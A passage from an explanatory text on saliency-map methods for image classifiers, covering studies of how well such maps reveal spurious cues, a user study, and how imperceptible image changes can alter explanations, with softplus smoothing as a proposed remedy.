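In the 2020 experiment, the researchers knew where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied users who don't know the spurious cue. It tested the gradient map, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but no LRP rule. The images were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and the cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

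The methods could highlight the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. They also raised false alarms. The next table gives the SSIM between a map of an image with the tag and an ideal map that marks only the tag, for networks that relied on the tag and networks that ignored it.

| Images | Gradient, relies on tag | Gradient, ignores tag | Integrated Gradients, relies on tag | Integrated Gradients, ignores tag |
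|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For the dog images, someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it, which is a good reason to repeat Lapuschkin and colleagues' check by removing the tag.

In a second study with 200 people, only some participants knew about the possible cues. Among those who did not, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions. The maps made them less confident, but not enough to reject the classifier. Knowing about the cues did not change the median. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues for a more favourable view. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues, and according to its subtitle,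 some may be effective.

Conditions were favourable in the horse case, which seems to contradict the 2022 results because nobody had suspected the source tag. The tag was visible, stayed in nearly the same place, and appeared in a fifth of the horse photographs that the researchers examined. For one of their measures, Adebayo and colleagues instead assume that the user sees only images without the cue, so no heatmap can highlight it.

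### Small changes to the image

A map can also mislead because someone has tampered with the image. *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) showed that changes too small for a person to notice can drastically alter the maps produced by LRP and other methods, while the network's output stays nearly the same. A map that shows no relevance on a suspicious feature is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores it if the image comes from someone with an interest in hiding the feature's influence.

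Their explanation is curvature, which is how quickly a function's slope changes. The function sin(1000x)/1000 never moves more than 0.001 away from zero, yet its slope swings from 1 to −1 when x changes by about 0.003. If a network's output curves this sharply, a tiny change to the input can leave the output the same but reverse the gradient, along with any map that depends on it. Random noise is a much milder test because it rarely changes the input in the most damaging direction. The z+ rule's stability in Gibaru and Nyiri's noise test therefore doesn't guarantee stability under deliberate changes.

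Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing the network when computing the map. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

where z is here the neuron's sum. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as the sum passes zero. With β = 10, the softplus slope rises only from 0.475 to 0.525 between sums of −0.01 and 0.01, and a smaller β makes the bend gentler still. The original network still makes the prediction, so its accuracy doesn't suffer, but the map then explains a slightly different function. Softplus also leaves max-pooling as it was, so it would not prevent jumps like the one in the three-pixel network's map when pixel 3 rose from 2.9 to 3.1.
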